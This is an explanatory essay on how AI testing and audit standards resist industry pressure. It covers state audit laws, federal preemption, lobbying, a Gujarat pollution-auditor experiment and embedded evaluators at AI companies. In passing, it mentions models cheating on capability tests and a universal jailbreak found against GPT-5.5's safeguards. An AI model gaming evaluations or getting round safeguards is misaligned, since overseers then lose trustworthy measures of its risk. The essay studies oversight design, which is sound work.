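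A failed audit doesn't stop a release. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include breaking the developer's own framework. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it's 0.006%, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion.

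The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a designated federal regime instead of the state's rules, but only if that regime requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's. Morrison Foerster notes that the California and New York laws don't have this condition. The condition is the Act's one defence against a weaker federal system, and it wouldn't help if Congress overrode the state law altogether.

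### California licenses checkers before it has a test

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored one of them, said it carried out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, according to his office.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Its final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), prohibits anyone not registered with the state from selling an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law after 1 January 2029. Applicants supply contact details, any certifications they hold, their procedures and a description of up to 500 words, but they do not take an exam. Registered auditors must be competent and independent, and the state can remove those who break the rules.

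Earlier versions of the bill would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, but the letter quoted by the Assembly committee included a request for stronger guarantees of independence. Only the timing of the change suggests that lobbying weakened the job rule.

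SB 813 sets up a more select group, called independent verification organisations. In the version the Assembly committee examined on 1 July, a seven-member state commission would have written two levels of standards for AI systems. The minimum level would have shown whether a system met California law, and the advanced level whether it went well beyond it.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough to write standards for every industry that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the two levels and warned of conflicts with other states. The law Newsom signed, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the commission nor the two levels. These omissions closely match the groups' documented requests. The committee's staff also doubted the original design. They thought the commission might need more help and suggested working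 groups, which the final law includes.

Under the final version, a California state agency has until January 2028 to decide what makes a verification organisation trustworthy. Each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for approval, so the state will not write the tests itself.

Developers that can choose which approved organisation assesses them can in effect relax the standard by picking a lenient one. Suppose three organisations use different methods, and each has an independent 70% chance of failing a borderline developer. If the developer could learn how all three would rule before choosing, it would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of finding one that would pass it. Requiring them all to use the same test would make this much harder. But organisations with different tests may find problems that a single official test would miss, and nobody yet knows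 which test is best.

| | Who must have a check | Who approves the checker | Who pays | What a pass confers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer picks an auditor with "demonstrated competence" | The developer | A published finding of substantial compliance |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, under this law | The state registers auditors from 2029, without an exam | Usually the company under audit | A signed report |
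| California SB 813 | Nobody | A state agency, under criteria due by 2028 | The assessed company may pay | Evidence a court can consider but needn't accept |

None of the three gives a developer permission to release a model, and California explicitly refuses to endorse any system that passes. An Illinois bill from February 2026 would have given developers a far greater legal benefit for meeting much weaker requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. That bill is separate from SB 315, despite the similar name.

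The California laws may matter more later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If California makes audits compulsory, it will already have auditors to carry them out, which removes one of the trade groups' main objections.

### Can Congress override the states?

Some in the industry would prefer Congress to replace the state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to keep a version of this provision in the Senate's bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed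 that winter. Other companies and many Republicans wanted the same thing as OpenAI, so these attempts can't be attributed largely to its letter.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes a different bargain to Congress, which would turn the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override the states, and require a federal test of frontier models before release. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out in a clause-by-clause review, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that the government's evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

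The effect of such a test would depend on staffing. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each releases four models a year and a proper evaluation takes one team six weeks. Two teams could evaluate about 17 of the 20 models, so at least three a year would be released without a finished evaluation, and more if several arrived at once. A legislature could therefore weaken the rule by cutting the testers' budget, without amending the statute.

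Khan worries more that Congress could override state rules immediately, before federal tests exist for some of the most serious risks, such as loss of control. For a time, there might be neither state rules nor a working federal replacement. Khan also warns that audits and compulsory tests could burden smaller companies trying to reach the frontier. Large developers may therefore have a commercial reason to support rules that look strict, particularly rules that give nobody the power to stop their releases.

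Eight days later, Anthropic proposed the opposite on the central point. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also keep a model off the market until its developer complied with an Energy Department testing programme.

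A third design leaves the work to private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The federal government would license and oversee the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026), and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could discipline auditors or refer developers for enforcement. Licensing would fill the main gap in the Illinois law, which doesn't require anyone to approve auditors, though developers would still choose their own.

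Congress doesn't seem to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. Pressure for a national law now comes from several sources. Newsom called for action at every level of government when he signed California's audit laws, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

### Money on both sides

Disclosed lobbying budgets are a poor guide to what each company wanted. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on and exclude state lobbying in California and New York, where lawmakers were writing the testing duties.

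Campaign money is larger and easier to connect to AI policy. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

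In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A month later, Hochul agreed to sign a weaker version of his bill. The timing alone doesn't show that the campaign influenced her, though it is suggestive. The campaign was against Bores, Hochul had been hearing from the industry since the summer, and she already had an alternative in the law California had passed in September.

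## What helps a pass standard withstand pressure?

A company about to fail a test has far more reason to lobby over it than any one person the test protects. The economist Mancur Olson explained this general pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot to gain organise more readily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain, even when the large group has more at stake in total.

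Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $100 million each and spare 200 million people an average of $5 each in harm. The public would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that $1,000 of lobbying, on either side, changes the rule's chance of survival by one in a thousand. Lobbying against the rule would then be worth $100,000 to a developer that wants to defeat it. Lobbying for the rule would be worth $1 million to the public as a whole, but only half a cent to the person who paid for it, so each member of the public does better by leaving the lobbying to somebody else.

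George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry can offer politicians votes and money in return for favours. He concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was more concerned about established firms wanting the government to keep newcomers out, as in occupational licensing, than about weak rules.

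Lobbying can also produce a strict standard. If compliance costs $20 million a year regardless of company size, it takes 0.04% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion and half the revenue of one with $40 million, so the large developer might gladly pay. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture. It adds that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who could also press such a regulator to be strict. It concedes, though, that big technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of asking for new barriers.

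The two theories can be hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit law could reflect a wish to burden smaller rivals or head off stricter rules, or a sincere belief in audits.

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting came up as a means of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. These counts reflect the experts' beliefs and don't measure how often companies changed a rule.

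Control of information may matter most for test standards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the technology sector is prone to regulatory capture because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated, and officials know less than the firms they regulate. Officials who recognise this gap ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the firms.

### Putting the decision out of reach

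The Philippine Supreme Court could strike down most of the 1953 bar act because the constitution gave the court a power that Congress couldn't take away. The main drawback of such authority is that it protects bad standards from legislators as well as good ones.

No court or agency holds that kind of authority over frontier AI releases, but two state officials have some power over OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they let the company restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. The concession the group considers most important allows OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity when they make safety and security decisions.

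OpenAI agreed to this arrangement with outside officials, so it is harder to drop than a policy the company wrote for itself. Enforcement would be difficult, because a director who cares about revenue can almost always describe a release as good for humanity. Attorneys general are also politicians. The arrangement usefully moves the pressure to people with less money at stake, but it doesn't remove it.

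### Criteria on paper before the results

The Food and Drug Administration's two-month rule for Covid vaccines held in 2020 partly because the agency published it before any company had results. An AI developer could do the same by announcing, before it tests a model, how many attempts the model gets, how cheating will be scored and which result triggers restrictions. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the rule on cheating alone can affect the result.

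An outside evaluator could keep the tasks secret. The remaining drawback is rigidity. Nobody can foresee every way a model will cheat when writing a scoring rule, so the rule needs a procedure for unforeseen cases, and a company under pressure may claim that many cases were unforeseen.

A published number is also easy to relax if nobody has defined the harm it is meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, trace this problem through US controls on AI chips and models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports largely according to computing power. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a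 share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could bargain so freely because they had never defined "weaponisation" of AI, so nobody had to show that the danger had fallen.

They are probably right that a clear definition would have made the reversal politically harder. It's less clear that a definition would have prevented it, since a new administration can reject a precise rule as easily as a vague one. Their own definition is also broad enough that officials could argue about its wording for years. It covers any AI system with the immediate capability to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict.

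The episode also shows the limits of written reasons, because those the Commerce Department gave concerned who was paying for the controls, not whether the controls worked. A stronger rule would require the decision-maker to show how each change would have affected past cases. If seven of a developer's last ten models would have triggered restrictions under the old threshold and only two would under the new one, readers can grasp the size of the change without understanding the tests. The developer already has most of the scores, so this would take little extra work. The requirement would have helped with several of the unexplained changes that SaferAI found in company frameworks.

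### Separate judges and temporary exemptions

A company that sets a threshold and also decides on release can adjust the threshold to suit the decision. Giving the two jobs to separate bodies helps only if the outside body can finish its work. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the problem is fixed.

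The institute was independent and competent, and it found a serious fault, but it lacked the power to delay the release while it repeated the test. A tester that has this power and loses nothing from delay may keep asking for another round indefinitely. A fixed period for retesting, perhaps two weeks, would limit the delay.

Putting expiry dates on exemptions also helps, because legislatures and boards usually do nothing. Suppose Congress fails to act on 80% of proposals. A permanent exemption survives an attempt to repeal it 80% of the time, while a temporary one lapses 80% of the time because its supporters have to get a new law passed. In Olson's terms, an expiry date shifts the burden of organising from the scattered public to the company that benefits.

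Companies are good at organising, and each expiry gives them another occasion to lobby. Boeing won relief from its alerting deadline two days after the deadline passed, but it had to ask in public and make a concession in return. For AI, an exemption could end after 90 days or when the developer releases a new version, whichever comes first. Otherwise an exemption for a model that officials have examined could also cover a stronger, unexamined successor.

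### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The system had serious safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, could audit at most 15 factories a year, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

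It still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples properly cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

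- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

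Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still audited under the old rules. Auditors under those rules reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
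|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones. The main problem was therefore the old system's incentives, which finding more honest auditors wouldn't have fixed.

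Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. (This comparison leaves out factories in a separate trial of extra inspections.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up but had little effect on factories slightly over the limit.

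The emissions result is less secure than the one on reporting. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes caused the results, since every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

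### Auditing a developer

Under the Illinois law, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did. Gujarat's old safeguards, which included certifying and rotating auditors, were in some ways stricter than the Illinois law, and they failed. That is a strong reason to copy the system used for the experiment's treatment group, in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund.

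A common fund for audits would be easy to arrange. If five audits cost $10 million each and the five developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.025% of revenue would pay for them. Re-checks could also be powerful. If an auditor reports 20 tests and skews five in the client's favour, a second evaluator who repeats four tests at random has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five.

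Randomly assigning auditors is harder for AI, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model and they have different skills. AI test scores also depend more on the tester than chimney pollution readings do. Two honest evaluators may get very different scores from the same model because one wrote better prompts, so a re-check would sometimes punish an auditor for bad luck. The Gujarat auditors also compared their readings with a legal limit, whereas an AI auditor often has to use the developer's own threshold.

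*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits that would address some of these problems. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would see non-public material such as training processes, governance records and the inside of the models, and could interview staff. They would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

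The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more access, less trust in the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

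These levels measure how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so a developer with a weak framework could still reach a high level. The proposal partly addresses this by having auditors apply regulations and industry best practice alongside the company's own policy, but best practice in a young industry may not be very good.

The proposal is more tentative about money. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that prevent shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before staff move between them. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that inspects the accountants of US listed companies. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for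 audits. This is a reason to want the supervising body to be independent of those organisations, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman made a similar pledge later the same day. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company kept its safety commitments and to report incidents, and he asked other frontier companies to admit them too.

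Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluators directly, though it thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

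Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because an unfavourable safety finding could hurt a product it is helping to sell. ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings* reported that Accenture formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

METR does better on the letter's test. It takes no payment for this work, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them (METR's *Featured Research*). Six of its staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing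 what it covers (Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

These terms are much better than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may have taken some negotiation. Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, still needs approval to publish.

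Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. He is right that friendship can soften a judgement, and the Gujarat study offers no remedy for that. But in such a small field, a rule against all social ties might exclude nearly everyone qualified to do the work.

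### Can a company dismiss its evaluators?

Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. No law gives METR a right to stay at Anthropic, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have given up its power to end these arrangements.

OpenAI could drop an outside assessor without dismissing it, by declining to renew its contract. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed. An assessor that hopes for a second contract, or for wider access next time, has some of the same reasons to be agreeable as an auditor in Gujarat.

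A company can also leave an evaluation quietly. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the final text, but METR let them withdraw without any announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR warned that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

Outside evaluators' access depends on employees as well as contracts. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators who are allowed into the building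 learn much less if staff won't talk to them.

US disclosure rules give financial auditors some protection from client pressure. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. AI developers could accept the same duty for evaluators, along with a minimum term so that a dismissal couldn't take effect during an assessment. Developers could still remove an incompetent evaluator, but would find it harder to remove one for reporting unwelcome results.

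### How hard should a threshold be to change?

A threshold that nobody can change would resist all pressure, but it would soon be useless because models outgrow the tests, as Astra did with ExploitBench. If a test stays informative for six months and a legislature takes two years to replace it, the law relies on an uninformative test for three-quarters of that time. Audits go out of date even faster. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding.

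One option is to make the aim hard to change and the test easy to change. A law or a company's charter could fix the harm to prevent and the risk to tolerate, while a technical body replaced the test tasks every few months. Gupta and Reddie propose something similar, with a stable definition of weaponisation paired with live benchmarks. But whoever picks the new tasks can still relax the standard without changing the aim.

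When bar examiners switch exams, they match the new scale to the old one. An AI evaluator could do something similar by running ten existing models through both tests. If six models cross the threshold on the old test and only three do on the new one, the body that made the change should have to explain the difference. Ten models are too few to establish an exact match, and the new test may be the better one, but the comparison would reveal a large drop.

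Thresholds should arguably also be easier to tighten than to loosen. If wrongly loosening a threshold does ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing to, a developer should loosen it only when it is more than about 91% sure (10/11) that the change is safe. The same ratio would be hard to defend for a bar exam, where lowering the pass mark by 50 points out of 2,000 seems to do little damage. Supporters of loosening also tend to be better funded, and a slower procedure for loosening partly offsets that advantage.

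A strict ratchet, which allows only tightening, eventually makes a threshold stricter than the evidence supports. Suppose a model triggers restrictions if it solves 20 hacking tasks, so a lower trigger is stricter, and each year's evidence is equally likely to support raising or lowering the trigger by one. After ten annual reviews, a rule that accepts every change leaves the trigger at 20 on average. A ratchet accepts only the reductions, so the average is 15. A rule that accepts every reduction and half the increases gives an average of 17.5, which is still too strict. Developers would then have a good argument for ignoring the trigger or scrapping the whole policy.

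Making thresholds slow to loosen works better than banning loosening altogether. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately. Loosening one would require 60 days' public notice, a comparison with past models, and then an outside body's agreement. The looser threshold would apply only to models that the developer hadn't yet tested. This rule would sometimes delay a harmless model whose own test had shown that the threshold was too strict, so the outside body would need a narrow power to make exceptions.

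The power to tighten a standard quickly also needs a limit. Incumbents can use a scare to burden their rivals, and officials can use one to punish a company they dislike. Emergency restrictions could lapse after 90 days unless the outside body confirmed them on published evidence. A government could then act fast against a dangerous model but would soon have to show its reasons.
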